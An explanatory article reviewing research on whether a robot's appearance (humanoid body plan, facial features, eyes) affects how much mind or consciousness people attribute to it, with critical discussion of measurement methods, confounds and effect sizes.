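# Does a robot's appearance change whether people think it is conscious?

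## What it means to see a robot as conscious, and how it is measured

Perceived consciousness is the degree to which a person thinks a robot has an inner life. It is a fact about the person, so researchers can measure it without settling whether any robot has an inner life. Psychologists and specialists in human-robot interaction study what raises or lowers it, and the robot's appearance is one possible factor.

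Suppose one group of people sees a photograph of a humanoid robot (a machine with a head, torso and limbs arranged like a person's) in an office corridor, and another group sees a box on wheels in the same corridor. Both machines run the same software, so their programming gives no reason to attribute more thoughts or feelings to one than the other. If the first group still credits its robot with more of an inner life, the robot's appearance is responsible. Experimenters have run many versions of this comparison. Some change the body plan, or overall form, of the robot (human-shaped, animal-shaped, or a machine with wheels, a box or many legs). Others change the eyes, the face, the exposed wiring or the signs that the robot has power.

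Three claims are easily confused: that a robot is conscious, that people say it is conscious, and that people treat it as if it were. None of them establishes the others. People could attribute consciousness to a robot that has none, or fail to recognize it in one that does. *Robots and AI are not one moral category* (Küçükuncular, 2026), an opinion piece, distinguishes moral status, which depends on whether a system is conscious, from moral treatment, which is how people treat it whether or not it is conscious. On this view, claims about moral status need unusually strong evidence, while ordinary experiments can establish how people treat robots.

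How people treat a robot can also conflict with what they say about it. *Pay Them No Mind* (Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel, 2021) describes interviews with children who had abused Robovie, a robot with human-like features, in a shopping mall. Most of the children saw Robovie as more like a human than a machine, and about half thought it could perceive its surroundings.

### Agency and experience

The usual way of measuring this judgement goes back to *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, a one-page article in *Science*. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) wanted to know whether people compare minds on a single scale from less to more or along several dimensions. Their online survey had 13 characters, each with a picture and a short description. Seven were living humans, including a fetus, a five-year-old girl, a man in a persistent vegetative state and the respondent. The others were a frog, a dog, a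 chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a robot named Kismet.

Each survey covered one question, usually about a mental capacity such as the ability to feel pain. Respondents compared all 78 possible pairs of characters, marking on a five-point scale which of the two had more of the capacity. The surveys covered 18 capacities and six personal judgements, such as which character the respondent liked more. In total, 2,040 people completed 2,399 surveys.

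Gray and colleagues averaged the answers for each character and ran a factor analysis, a technique that reduces many correlated ratings to a few scores. Two scores accounted for 97% of the variation in these averages. They called one score "experience", meaning the perceived capacity to feel things such as pain, hunger or joy, and the other "agency", meaning the perceived capacity to plan, act and control oneself. "Mind perception" is the broader term for judging that something has mental capacities of any kind.

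*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) puts Kismet's agency between that of a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child, and its experience at about the level of a dead person. However, respondents had read in a caption that Kismet picks up social signals from sight and sound and returns "his own signals" through gaze, facial expression, posture and babble. The caption therefore covered communication and emotion recognition, two of the seven capacities that make up agency, so the survey can't show how much Kismet's face contributed.

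The two-part scheme has critics. Experience accounted for 88% of the variation and agency for only 8%, and Ladak and colleagues list rival accounts with one, three and five dimensions. But they also note that other researchers have found the same two dimensions when people judge robots.

Experience is the rating closest to consciousness, but the two only loosely match. Consciousness was one of the 18 capacities in the survey, where it was described as being capable of "having experiences and being aware of things". Gray and colleagues report that it correlated almost equally with experience (0.71) and agency (0.69), where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Asking people outright whether a robot is conscious therefore partly measures how competent they think it is, as well as how much they think it can feel. A question about "awareness" would measure something different again.

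The scheme was influential because it linked to moral judgments. When respondents chose which of two characters it would be more painful to harm, their answers followed experience (a correlation of 0.85) much more closely than agency (0.26). When they chose which deserved more punishment for causing a death, their answers followed agency (0.82) much more closely than experience (0.22). Gray and colleagues concluded that agency goes with being a moral agent, who can do right or wrong, and experience with being a moral patient, who can be wronged and whose treatment matters for its own sake. These correlations are across thirteen characters, one of which was a robot, and they don't show whether a robot that seemed to feel more would get more protection.

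### How low the ratings start

For more recent machines, the fullest set of ratings comes from Ladak and colleagues' own survey. They had 975 US residents rate 14 AI systems and 12 other things, from a rock to an adult human. Each participant rated 13 of the 26 on scales from 0 to 100, based on a name, a two-sentence description and a picture. Two questions covered agency (making plans, exercising self-control), two covered experience (feeling pain, feeling pleasure), and two covered moral patiency (how wrong it would be to harm the thing, how much it deserves moral concern).

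| Average rating, 0–100 | Lowest AI system | Highest AI system | Lowest of all 26 | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Jennie, 21.85 | Cicero, 39.42 | Rock, 4.01 | 93.72 |
| Experience | Roomba, 4.86 | Jennie, 16.87 | Plate, 3.64 | 96.93 |
| Moral patiency | Roomba, 18.41 | Jennie, 35.92 | Rock, 11.74 | 95.39 |

Jennie is a robotic puppy that the company Tombot designed for companionship. Roomba is a vacuum cleaner, and Cicero is a program from Meta that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy.

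The experience ratings are very low. Participants gave ChatGPT about as much capacity for pleasure and pain as a rock, and even Jennie, the robot puppy, rated far below an ant. Sophia, a humanoid built for conversation, rated no higher than Replika, a companion chatbot with a virtual human-like body. Both rated slightly above most of the other systems and slightly below Jennie. Replacing a box with a humanoid can therefore produce a real rise of a few points and still leave the robot well below an insect. The ratings were collected before the paper appeared in April 2025, and opinion may have changed since.

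Ratings of moral patiency started higher than ratings of experience. Ladak and colleagues suggest that having a physical body might raise a system's rating, since the four highest-rated systems (Jennie, Sophia, the four-legged robot Spot and a Tesla self-driving car) all have one. However, Roomba also has a body and was rated lowest.

### Scales, direct questions, reaction times and choices

Many people can see some consciousness in a system even when its average rating is low. In *Do You Mind?* (2023), Scott, Niess and colleagues showed 100 online workers a short video of the voice assistant Alexa, the language model GPT-3 or a robot vacuum cleaner, and asked them to rate its consciousness from 0 to 10. Sixty-three gave a score of 2 or more, which Scott and colleagues counted as perceiving some consciousness. When asked whether it "feels like something" to be the system, a phrase from the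 philosopher Thomas Nagel, 27 people answered "definitely yes" and 30 answered "definitely not".

The figure of 63 in 100 seems hard to reconcile with the averages in the table. Part of the gap arises because the figure counts everyone who answered above 1, so a 2 counts the same as a 10. The sample was also small, and it came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace, where Scott and colleagues rejected 33 further responses as incomplete or clearly automated. The videos were not neutral either, since in one of them Alexa claims to have a tattoo and to have worried that the user's tattoo hurt. The result shows that some people will call a machine somewhat conscious when a researcher asks them directly, but it is weak evidence about how many will.

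*It feels, therefore it is* (Koban and Banks, 2023) reanalysed six earlier studies, with 967 people in all, to test how well ratings of a robot's capacities predict whether people say it has a mind. Participants had watched or met the same humanoid robot, called Ray, whose behaviour a hidden operator controlled. They rated 20 of its mental capacities from 1 to 7, then answered yes or no to whether it had "a mind".

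Participants' ratings of the robot's capacity to feel emotions best predicted a "yes". With the other ratings held constant, each extra point raised the odds of a "yes" by a factor of 1.76, enough to move a 50% chance to about 64%. Basic perception and action, such as moving on its own, had a weaker link (a factor of 1.40, or 50% to 58%). For social and moral judgement, such as telling right from wrong, the factor was 1.08, which Koban and Banks could not distinguish from no link.

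The ratings and the explicit statement that a robot has a mind are related, but neither can substitute for the other. In the largest of the six studies, 410 people rated Ray's capacity to feel at an average of 3.50 out of 7, which is below the midpoint, yet 56% of them said that it had a mind. It is also unclear which judgment influences the other. Participants answered both sets of questions after seeing the robot, so they may have inferred a mind from its apparent feelings, or decided at once that it had a mind and then chosen ratings to match. Since every study used the same humanoid, the analysis cannot show whether fewer people would have said that a wheeled box had a mind.

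Both kinds of question also depend on people being willing to report what they think. Koban and Banks mention older research in which people denied that machines have minds right after behaving socially towards one. This is partly why researchers use reaction-time tests. In an implicit association test, a person sorts words or pictures with two keys, and the experimenter compares speeds. If someone sorts faster when "robot" shares a key with words for feeling than with words for the absence of feeling, that person probably links robots closely with feeling. In *Real-world implicit association task for studying mind perception*, participants sort live actions by a human actor and the robot Pepper, while a computer records response times and the path of the mouse.

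Indirect measures do not always agree with direct ones. Keijsers and colleagues report that Banks inferred how much mind people implicitly saw in robots from how they explained the robots' behaviour, and found no significant relation between this measure and their answers when asked whether the robot had a mind. Keijsers and colleagues suspect this was partly because the question was either-or, and partly because the study also included a human, next to whom any robot would seem mindless.

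Researchers can also measure what people do, including whom they save, whom they harm, and whether they hurt a robot when given the chance. Keijsers and colleagues told participants that a robot either could or could not think and feel, then let them interact with it and gave them an opportunity to humiliate it. Across two experiments, this information could change how acceptable people found abusing the robot, but it did not make them less likely to mistreat it themselves. In *I saw it on YouTube*, Kuster et al. examined 160 people's responses to videos of Boston Dynamics robots and a Roomba. They suggest that unexpectedly human-like abilities may do more than appearance to make people see a mind, while appearance may attract more compassion. An experimenter who records only ratings of mind could miss an effect of appearance on how people treat the robot.

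### Groups, confounds and effect sizes

An experimenter could run the corridor comparison in two ways. The first is to show each photograph to a separate group. Participants then have little chance to guess what is being compared, but some people rate everything high and others rate everything low, and it takes a large sample for those habits to average out. The second is to have each person rate both photographs. Personal habits then largely cancel out, but participants can see what is changing and may exaggerate the contrast.

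Experimenters have to watch for confounds, which are unintended differences between conditions that could explain the result. For example, Jennie, a lifelike robot puppy, got the highest experience rating of the 14 systems, but participants had also read that it gives emotional support and responds to touch with facial expressions. Ladak and colleagues think that its looks and its social purpose both contributed, but they can't tell from their data how much each mattered. To keep the lighting or background of a single picture from skewing the ratings, they drew each picture at random from three of the same system. Which one a participant saw made almost no difference.

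Keijsers and colleagues used written stories about a mistreated robot. Readers might side with a robot that protests emotionally only because any protest reminds them that mistreatment is bad, so the researchers added a version in which the robot responds without emotion.

To compare results across different scales, researchers convert them into a standardised effect size, most often Cohen's *d*. This is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely ratings spread around their average. In an invented example, the humanoid averages 30 out of 100, the box averages 20 and the standard deviation is 20 in both groups, so *d* = (30 − 20) / 20 = 0.5. Ladak and colleagues call 0.8 or more large, 0.5 to 0.8 medium, and anything lower small, provided it is statistically significant. With a medium effect, the two groups' ratings still overlap a lot.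 If the ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.5 means that about 69% of the people who saw the humanoid rate it above the box's average, compared with 50% if the pictures made no difference. The 69% figure is only a rough guide for ratings of robots' experience, because these cluster near zero.

When each person rates both pictures, some researchers calculate *d* by dividing by how much the difference between the two ratings varies from person to person. That variation is smaller when people who rate one picture high also rate the other high. If the two ratings correlate at 0.8, the same ten points give a *d* of about 0.79. A difference can be statistically significant without being large. It is significant when chance alone would seldom produce one that large, so with hundreds of participants even very slight differences can be significant. Ladak and colleagues' participants rated Wysa,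 a mental-health chatbot, significantly higher on experience than Roomba, though both were close to the bottom of the scale.

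## Body plan: ratings of 251 real robots

Comparing one humanoid with one box on wheels can mislead if either machine is unusual. The humanoid might look like a toy, or the box might have two headlights that people take for eyes. Researchers can reduce this risk by collecting ratings of many real robots and checking which features go with high ratings. *What is Human-like?* (Phillips, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) introduced one source of pictures, the Anthropomorphic Robot Database (ABOT), which covers 251 robots.

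With 251 robots, researchers can test two hypotheses that Malle compares in *Perceived Mind and Morality of Machines*. What he calls the traditional hypothesis is that the more human a robot looks, the more human a mind people see in it. Malle favours the alternative, that looking human consists of several separate features and each leads people to infer different mental capacities. Adding hair and adding arms should have the same kind of effect if the traditional hypothesis is right, but if the alternative is right, arms might make a robot seem better at planning without making it seem more able to feel.

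### How ABOT describes a robot

Malle, one of ABOT's creators, and his collaborators gathered 29 features of robots' appearance from earlier research and kept the 16 that people could judge reliably. They recruited 1,216 online participants, each of whom judged one feature, such as a mouth, in 50 or more robots. About 25 people judged each feature of each robot, and the robot's score for that feature is the share who said it was present. One robot in Malle's slides scores 1 for eyes, arms and legs, 0 for a nose and eyelashes, and 0.60 for a mouth, which means about 15 of 25 people thought it had a mouth.

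The team next ran a principal components analysis, a relative of the factor analysis that Gray and colleagues used on minds. It finds features that tend to occur together on the same robots. Three groups accounted for 73.5% of the variation in the 16 scores:

- surface features: skin, head hair, eyelashes, eyebrows, a nose, clothing, and looking male or female
- body parts, which Malle calls "body-manipulators": torso, arms, hands, fingers and legs
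- facial features: head, face, eyes and mouth

The first group includes a nose and eyebrows because robots with eyebrows usually have skin and hair too, while many robots have eyes and a mouth but none of these.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RoSIP*, list a fourth group from the original ABOT work, wheels and treads, which Malle's slides omit. With only the other three groups, a box-shaped robot that rolls can have the same scores as one that can't move.

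Another 144 people rated how human-like the robots looked overall. According to Communications of the ACM, the resulting scale runs from 0, for "not at all human-like", to 100, for something that nobody could tell from a person. The three groups of features together predict 80% of overall human-likeness. The scores of six robots from Malle's slides show that different combinations of features can produce similar overall scores.

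| Robot | Human-likeness (0–100) | Body parts (0–1) | Face (0–1) | Surface (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erica | 89.6 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| BINA48 | 73.0 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Furhat | 63.4 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Nao | 45.9 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| Thor | 42.3 | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Jibo | 1.4 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

BINA48 is a realistic head with almost nothing below it, yet people rate it as much more human-like than Nao, which has arms, legs, a torso and a face but no skin or hair. A higher rating therefore doesn't always mean that a robot's body plan is closer to a human's, since skin and hair can raise the rating a lot.

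### Ratings of all 251 robots

In *Wall-E vs. Terminator*, Giebeler, Wahn and Wiese (2026) used ABOT to ask which of these features make people see a mind in a robot. Three hundred people from English-speaking countries rated pictures of the 251 robots, giving each robot 30 ratings for agency and 30 for experience. Each participant must therefore have rated at least 25 robots on average, which gave them many chances to compare robots.

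Giebeler and colleagues split each rating into two capacities, agency and experience, which TU Berlin defines on the study's website. Agency consists of acting (doing something for a particular purpose) and planning (thinking about and deciding what to do). Experience consists of feeling (experiencing something emotional) and sensing (recognising something, especially by sight, hearing, smell, taste or touch).

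Under these definitions, a robot can get a higher score for experience or agency from people who don't think it is conscious. Someone who thinks a robot has a working camera and nothing more could reasonably say that it can sense, which would raise its experience score. Similarly, a factory robot that tightens bolts is doing something for a purpose, so people who think it has no mind at all could give it some credit for agency. The feeling item comes closest to consciousness, and other researchers can look at it on its own because TU Berlin's website has separate scores for each item.

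As in earlier work, robots got higher ratings for agency than for experience. To find out which features mattered, Giebeler and colleagues used stepwise regression, which tests different combinations of predictors and keeps those that improve the prediction enough to justify the extra complexity. The predictors were the body, face and surface scores, along with interactions between them. An interaction would mean, for example, that adding arms and legs changes the ratings of a robot with a face by a different amount than those of a robot without one.

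*Wall-E vs. Terminator* found that body parts explained a significant part of the variation in perceived agency, especially in combination with facial features. Perceived experience depended on body parts, face and surface details. The abstract and website don't give percentages, so we can't tell from them how much each group of features contributed.

The link between bodies and agency fits the definition of agency. Arms and hands are for doing things, so people can guess from a still picture of them what the robot is built to do. It is less obvious why a body should raise ratings of experience. Perhaps people find it easier to imagine pain or touch in something with limbs, or perhaps a more complete robot simply looks more advanced. The ratings don't distinguish between these explanations.

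Both ratings rose with overall human-likeness, but experience levelled off at medium levels. If that holds generally, adding realistic skin to a robot that already has a body and a face may do little to increase perceived experience. Agency followed a more complicated curve, with a dip at around 75% human-likeness. Giebeler and colleagues compare the dip to the uncanny valley, the idea that people react badly to robots that look almost but not quite human.

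The dip in agency ratings could be due to missing body parts rather than unease. Two of the robots near that point on the scale, BINA48 (73.0) and Han (77.0), are realistic heads with little or no body (their body scores are 0.02 and 0.27). Since robots with more body parts tend to get higher agency ratings, robots like these should get low ones even if nobody finds them unsettling. Erica and the other robots near the top of the scale have bodies, so agency ratings would rise again there. Two robots are too few to confirm this, but attributing the dip to unease would first require comparing equally human-like robots with and without limbs.

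### Twenty-four robots and a finer scale of mind

Malle had tested the same idea earlier with fewer robots and a more detailed measure of mind. He developed the five-dimension account that Ladak and colleagues mention. In four studies, he and his collaborators asked people about more than 70 mental capacities and kept finding three main groups. These were affect (emotions and bodily feelings), moral and social cognition, and "reality interaction" (roughly, the ability to perceive the world and act in it). Sometimes affect split into positive and negative, and moral cognition separated from social cognition, giving five groups in total. The finished scale has 20 questions, according to George Mason University's database of measures for human-robot interaction.

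For the comparison with appearance, Malle picked 24 ABOT robots from the high and low ends of each group of features. He had 510 people rate one robot each, about 21 people per robot, and averaged their answers. This kept people from exaggerating the differences between robots, but it made the averages noisier.

Overall human-likeness correlated at 0.60 with ratings of affect, 0.52 with social and moral cognition, and 0.49 with reality interaction. Squaring these correlations shows that a straight-line relationship with human-likeness accounts for about 36%, 27% and 24% of the variation in the robots' average ratings. The differences are too uncertain to show that looking human matters most for feelings. With only 24 robots, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.26 to 0.81 for affect and 0.11 to 0.75 for reality interaction. Malle also chose robots from the extremes, which tends to make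 correlations larger than they would be among robots picked at random.

The three groups of features also each predicted different capacities, according to Robohub's *What People See in a Robot* (2018), which summarises a talk by Malle. In both his study and that of Giebeler and colleagues, robots that look more human get higher ratings of mind on average, but different parts of a robot affect different judgements, so a single scale of human-likeness misses some of these effects.

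The two studies' results are harder to match feature by feature. Giebeler and colleagues count sensing as part of experience, while Malle's scale puts perceiving the world under "reality interaction", separate from having emotions. If eyes make a robot look as if it can see, they would raise "experience" in one study and "reality interaction" in the other, even if people made the same judgement in both. The studies also differ on the shape of the relationship. Malle's correlations assume a straight line, so they would miss both a levelling off in experience and a dip in agency.

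### An experiment in which the humanoid scored lower

Both studies compared existing robots without changing anything about them. In *Anthropomorphism of Robots*, Crowell, Deska and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment that held more things constant, and got a result that seems to contradict both.

Ninety-nine undergraduates watched a video, about three and a half minutes long, in which a student talks to a robot. The robot was either Nao, the small humanoid in the table above, or PeopleBot, a taller machine with cameras above a shelf and a pair of grippers. Both robots followed the same script, demonstrating some of their abilities and then discussing college football. They spoke in the same voice and made similar movements. Before the video, participants heard either that the robot acted on its own or that a person was controlling it from another room.

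Participants were more willing to apply humanlike traits to PeopleBot than to Nao (p = 0.02; chance would produce a difference this large about one time in fifty), the opposite of what Crowell and colleagues expected. The researchers suspect that Nao looked like a toy because it is 1.9 feet tall, while PeopleBot is about 5 feet. To compensate, they had put Nao on a table so that both heads were at the same height, and they cite research in which height differences of up to 0.7 feet had little effect on people's opinions. But these robots differed by more than three feet, and viewers could presumably still tell that Nao was small.

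The rankings also call for caution because they don't measure how much of a mind people see in a robot, only which traits suit it best. Participants ranked 14 adjectives from most to least applicable. Seven were humanlike traits, such as thoughtful, sympathetic and jealous, and seven described behaviour or physique, such as agile, energetic and muscular. The ranks always add up to 105, so a robot can do better on one set only by doing worse on the other. If Nao's legs made it look agile, "thoughtful" would slip down the list, even among people who thought Nao as thoughtful as PeopleBot.

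It is also unclear how much the two robots differed in appearance. Crowell and colleagues confirmed that participants saw them differently, but their scale measured how graceful, expressive, useful, controllable, durable and smooth a robot seems, not how human it looks. PeopleBot's grippers were partly meant to suggest arms, and Nao scores only 45.9 out of 100 on ABOT's scale.

The experiment is consistent with the finding that human-like robots get higher ratings on average. A trend across 251 robots can include many pairs in which the more human-looking robot scores lower, and this may be one of them. But the experiment does count against the stronger assumption that any humanoid will seem more human in character than any machine without a human shape. Participants also had more than looks to judge by, because they had listened to the robots talk for several minutes. On a separate checklist,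 they gave more humanlike social qualities to robots that they believed a person was controlling. Crowell and colleagues think the participants may have been describing that person.

### Hesitation before the answer

The same rating could come from people with different degrees of certainty. Someone who rates a robot's capacity to feel at zero may be certain, or may have been inclined to give a higher answer but decided that it would be silly. Giebeler, in *In the Face of Uncertainty*, announced a study for 2025 that tries to separate these two cases. She suggests that people may hesitate to say robots have experiences partly because it feels like breaking a social norm.

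Giebeler grouped 20 robots by how prominent their bodies and faces were. Participants judged the robots on eight questions about acting, planning, feeling and sensing while a computer tracked the cursor. In tests of this kind, a cursor path that bends towards the other answer before settling suggests that the person was undecided. Giebeler predicted that prominent faces would make robots seem more capable of experience, that complex bodies would make them seem more capable of agency, and that people would hesitate more when judging experience.

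*Wall-E versus Terminator*, a poster by Giebeler and Wiese, presented an earlier plan that used a different task. Each of 104 participants would see a word such as "reason" or "love" with two robots and choose the robot that fitted the word better. As of October 2026, neither study appears to have reported results. The prediction about faces has only partial support, from the 251-robot ratings, where the face was one of three groups of features that were associated with perceived experience.

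### What averages hide

Giebeler and colleagues collected 30 ratings of each robot on each dimension, and Malle averaged the answers of about 21 people per robot. Averaging is sensible for comparing designs, but it makes features look much better at predicting a single viewer's rating than they are.

Suppose people rate 200 robots' capacity for experience on a scale from 0 to 100. The 100 robots with faces average 30, and the 100 without faces average 22. Within each group, the robots' true averages have a standard deviation of 4, because the robots also differ in other ways. People's ratings of the same robot vary much more, with a standard deviation of 20.

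The usual statistical measure of variation is the variance, which is the standard deviation squared. The two halves each lie 4 points from the overall average of 26, so faces contribute a variance of 16. Other differences between robots contribute another 16. Disagreement between viewers contributes 400 to single ratings, but most of it cancels out when researchers average 30 people's ratings, leaving 400 / 30, or about 13.

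| Source of variance (invented numbers) | Single ratings | Averages of 30 people |
|---|---|---|
| Face or no face | 16 | 16 |
| Other differences between robots | 16 | 16 |
| Differences between viewers | 400 | 13 |
| Total | 432 | 45 |
| Share due to faces | 4% | 35% |

The effect of having a face is eight points in both columns, but it explains 4% of the variation in one and 35% in the other. If we choose one robot with a face and one without at random, and a different person rates each, the robot with the face gets the higher rating about 61% of the time. If faces made no difference, it would do so 50% of the time. If 30 people rate each robot and we compare the averages, the robot with the face has the higher average about 85% of the time.

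Malle's correlation of 0.60 therefore measures how well human-likeness predicts a group's average opinion of a robot, and it would be a poor guide to what one person will think. The 97% of variation that two scores accounted for in Gray and colleagues' survey has the same limitation, since it also came from averages. Averaging doesn't distort the eight-point difference, so it helps when researchers report differences in points as well as shares of variation.

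### Faces come with other features

Even the eight points might be due to other features that robots with faces tend to share. A robot that talks to children is more likely to have a face than a robot that moves pallets, and it is also more likely to be small, colourful and friendly-looking.

In the same invented example, suppose a robot with no face and a hard, angular casing has an average rating of 20. A soft, rounded casing adds 10 points and a face adds 2. Rounded casings are found on 80 of the 100 robots with faces and 20 of the 100 without. The robots with faces then average 20 + 2 + (0.8 × 10) = 30, and the others average 20 + (0.2 × 10) = 22. The difference is eight points, as before, but the face adds only two of them.

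Regression can't separate the two effects because a rounded casing isn't one of ABOT's 16 features, so its estimate for the face would include all eight points. Adding more robots of the same kinds would not help, because they would have the same mix of features. If the researchers had recorded the type of casing, regression could separate the effects, because some robots have a face and an angular casing and others have a rounded casing and no face.

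ABOT's robots differ in ways that the three groups of features capture poorly or not at all. The ROBO-GAP dataset contains ratings of how old, masculine, feminine or gender-neutral each of the 251 robots looks. A robot that resembles a child may seem more able to feel and less able to plan than one that resembles an adult, whatever its limbs and eyes are like. ABOT's robots also date from before 2018, and Hu and colleagues added 49 more, mostly from 2023 onwards, to cover a wider variety of forms.

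Malle looked for robots that scored high on surface features, such as realistic skin and hair, but low on facial features, and found none. Nobody seems to have built one, so we can't use ratings of real robots to learn whether skin would make a faceless machine seem more able to feel.

Experimenters can instead change one feature of a robot and keep the rest the same. This is difficult with body plan, because a humanoid and a spider-shaped robot, both of which experimenters have used in videos of mistreatment, have few parts in common. Smaller features are easier to isolate. *The presence of robot eyes affects perception of mind* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment that changes only whether a robot has eyes.

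## Eyes: the same robot with and without them

Jari Hietanen and Samuli Linnunsalo of Tampere University in Finland and Dennis Küster of the University of Bremen ran the experiment that Dolan describes. Their paper, "The impact of eyes on attributions of agency and experience in humanoid robots", appeared in *Consciousness and Cognition*. Linnunsalo told Dolan that surprisingly many new humanoids have no eyes. The team wanted to know whether just adding eyes would make people see more of a mind in a robot.

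The researchers used an AI image generator to make realistic full-body pictures of humanoids, then digitally removed the eyes from a copy of each. ScienceBlog's *Eyes Affect Our Perception of a Humanoid Robot’s Mind* reports two dozen robots, consistent with Dolan's total of 48 pictures, and describes the area where the eyes had been as smooth and blank. Each pair of pictures was otherwise the same, so a rounded casing or a friendly shape can't explain a difference in their ratings, as it could when people rated real robots with and without faces.

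Some of the robots had a child's proportions and others an adult's. Some had a solid, human-like face with built-in eyes, while others had a screen for a face. Some faced the viewer and others turned away.

### What the ratings showed

Two hundred adults from Western, English-speaking countries each saw 24 of the pictures and answered four questions about each robot on a scale from 1 to 9. An average of 100 people saw each picture. According to heise online's *People are more likely to attribute consciousness to robots with eyes*, the questions covered self-control, acting with deliberation, telling right from wrong, feeling emotions, and having a personality and consciousness. Because there were more topics than questions, at least one question must have combined several topics, so the answers can't isolate the effect of eyes on perceived consciousness.

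None of these topics is eyesight, whereas TU Berlin's definition of experience included sensing. Eyes could therefore affect the results of this experiment only by making people think a robot had more self-control or a greater capacity for fear.

Tampere University's *Eyes affect our perception of a humanoid robot’s mind* (2025) found that robots with eyes were rated higher for both agency and experience than robots without them. This held for childlike and adult robots, and for eyes on a screen as well as eyes built into the face. The effect on both ratings was larger for childlike robots, perhaps because childlike faces tend to have large eyes, so removing them changes more of the picture.

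Robots with screen faces got slightly higher ratings than robots with solid faces. The researchers suspect this is because people associate screens with advanced computers. But the eye comparison used the same robot with and without eyes, while this one used different robots, so other differences between them could also explain the higher ratings.

Neither Dolan nor Tampere University gives the size of the effect on agency or experience. Linnunsalo says that eyes "strongly" shape perceived mind, but a consistent difference can still be small. If 200 people each rated robots with and without eyes, and the gap between a person's two average ratings had a standard deviation of one point, an average gap of only about 0.14 points on the nine-point scale would be statistically significant.

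heise online reports that robots have to look human-like before people attribute consciousness to them, but the experiment can't establish this because every robot in the pictures was a humanoid. It also can't show whether eyes would have as much effect on a box on wheels. Linnunsalo had a related problem in a study of infants that compared a humanoid with a vase. He told PsyPost's *Robots eye contact elicits human like responses in infants* that because the vase had no eyes, the infants might have been responding mainly to the robot's eyes, regardless of how the rest of it looked.

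Hietanen's team measured perceived agency and experience, but didn't ask participants how wrong it would be to harm either version of the robot. Hietanen says that eyes can shape how people perceive the moral status of robots. That may be true, since ratings of experience correlated with moral concern in Gray and colleagues' survey.

### Sorting pictures and words

The second experiment gave 100 new participants an implicit association test, a timed sorting task with two keys. In one round of the standard version, the left key is for robots with eyes and words that suggest agency, and the right key is for eyeless robots and words that suggest a lack of agency. In another round, the pictures swap keys, so eyeless robots share the left key with the agency words.

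When the word "planful" appears on the screen, the correct key is the left one in both rounds. But someone who associates eyes with planning should press it faster when it is also the key for robots with eyes. If that person takes 700 milliseconds on average in the first round and 780 in the second (these numbers are invented), the 80-millisecond difference measures the association.

Fifty-one participants sorted words about agency, such as "autonomous" and "planful" versus "passive" and "mindless". The other 49 sorted words about experience, such as "emotional" and "sensitive" versus "impassive" and "unfeeling". The researchers chose the words after a pilot study in which 50 adults rated adjectives. Participants also saw pictures of five robots from the first experiment, each with and without eyes. The first group associated more agency with the robots that had eyes, and the second group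 associated more experience with them.

The two experiments found an effect in the same direction, and Linnunsalo was surprised by how well they agreed. But different people took part in each, so the results can't show whether those who associated eyes most strongly with feeling would also have given the highest ratings. The missing eyes weakened the association with experience even more among participants who reported a high interest in new technology. The team suggests that such people expect modern robots to have some level of feeling, and that an eyeless face goes against this expectation. Only 49 people sorted experience words, so that result needs repeating.

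A fast pairing is weaker evidence of perceived consciousness than a stated belief. Most people would probably sort "dragon" faster with "fire" than with "ice", even though they don't believe in dragons. Similarly, because almost everything people know of that has emotions also has eyes, someone could associate eyes with emotion and still be certain that no robot feels anything.

The test is also comparative, so people would get the same result if they saw no mind in either robot but found "unfeeling" an especially good word for the one without eyes. People might also find it easy to put "mindless", "unfeeling" and "eyeless" on the same key because all three describe something missing. "Mindless" and "unfeeling" also sound worse than "sensitive" and "planful", so if the eyeless robots look unpleasant, people might be pairing unpleasant pictures with unpleasant words.

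Superficial changes can shift associations of this kind. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* cites work by Addison and colleagues in which changing only a robot's colour altered people's implicit associations about its mental properties, though few people would say, if asked, that a robot's colour shows how much it can think.

### Does the effect come before conscious thought?

Tampere University concludes from the sorting test that eyes increase mind perception "at an early, preconscious level of information processing". ScienceBlog goes further, saying that the brain makes the connection before people have finished registering the image.

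The test doesn't show either of these things. Participants could see each picture clearly, and they had to notice whether the robot had eyes, because that was the only difference between its two versions. They then had time to choose a key and press it. The result supports the more modest claim that the association can affect people's responses when nobody asks for their opinion and they have little time to form one.

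The researchers could test whether the effect begins before awareness by flashing each robot for a few hundredths of a second and immediately covering it with a pattern, so that participants couldn't say whether it had eyes. If the eyes still changed how fast participants recognised a word like "emotional", that would directly support the claim that the effect is preconscious.

People can respond without being asked and still be able to prevent the response. *Perspective-taking is spontaneous but not automatic* (O'Grady, Scott-Phillips and colleagues) makes this distinction about a different social response, imagining what somebody else can see. A response to a robot's eyes could likewise be spontaneous without being preconscious or unavoidable.

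### Seeing the table from a mannequin's side

Research on how people imagine what others see also offers a way to test whether people react to a robot's human appearance without believing it has a mind. Zhao and Malle published seven such studies in 2022. *Human-like interactions prompt people to take a robot's perspective* (Ye, Minato and colleagues, 2023) describes a task used in this research. A participant sees a picture or short video of a robot across a table, with a digit between them that is a 6 from the participant's side and a 9 from the robot's. The experimenter asks only which number is on the table. Someone who answers "9" has apparently taken the robot's viewpoint without being told to.

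Zhao and Malle found that people didn't take the visual perspective of things without a human appearance, and took it more often for figures that looked highly human. They did so even when they found a human-looking figure eerie or it obviously had no mind. One such figure was a doll that Zhao and Malle presented as either a robot or a mannequin (Fărăgău, Boudhar and colleagues, 2025, *Visual Perspective Taking with Social Robots*).

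Zhao and Malle's explanation, the "mere appearance hypothesis", is that people learn responses to other humans and extend them to anything that looks similar enough, whether or not they think it has a mind. This could also explain the sorting test. People have spent their lives among others who have both eyes and feelings, so they may associate the two even when they look at a machine. The ratings from the first experiment are harder to explain this way, because those participants were judging what the robot could do. But even there, someone might rate a robot 3 instead of 2 for fear without seriously believing that it can be afraid.

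Later experiments partly support the hypothesis. Berio reports in *Try to see it my way* that people took a humanoid's viewpoint whether or not it could perceive its surroundings. People who copy a robot's movements also don't necessarily believe it has a mind. In *Bridging the Mechanical and the Human Mind*, nearly everyone who sat with a lifelike android mimicked it, although people in a pretest had been less likely to attribute mental states to the android in person than on video.

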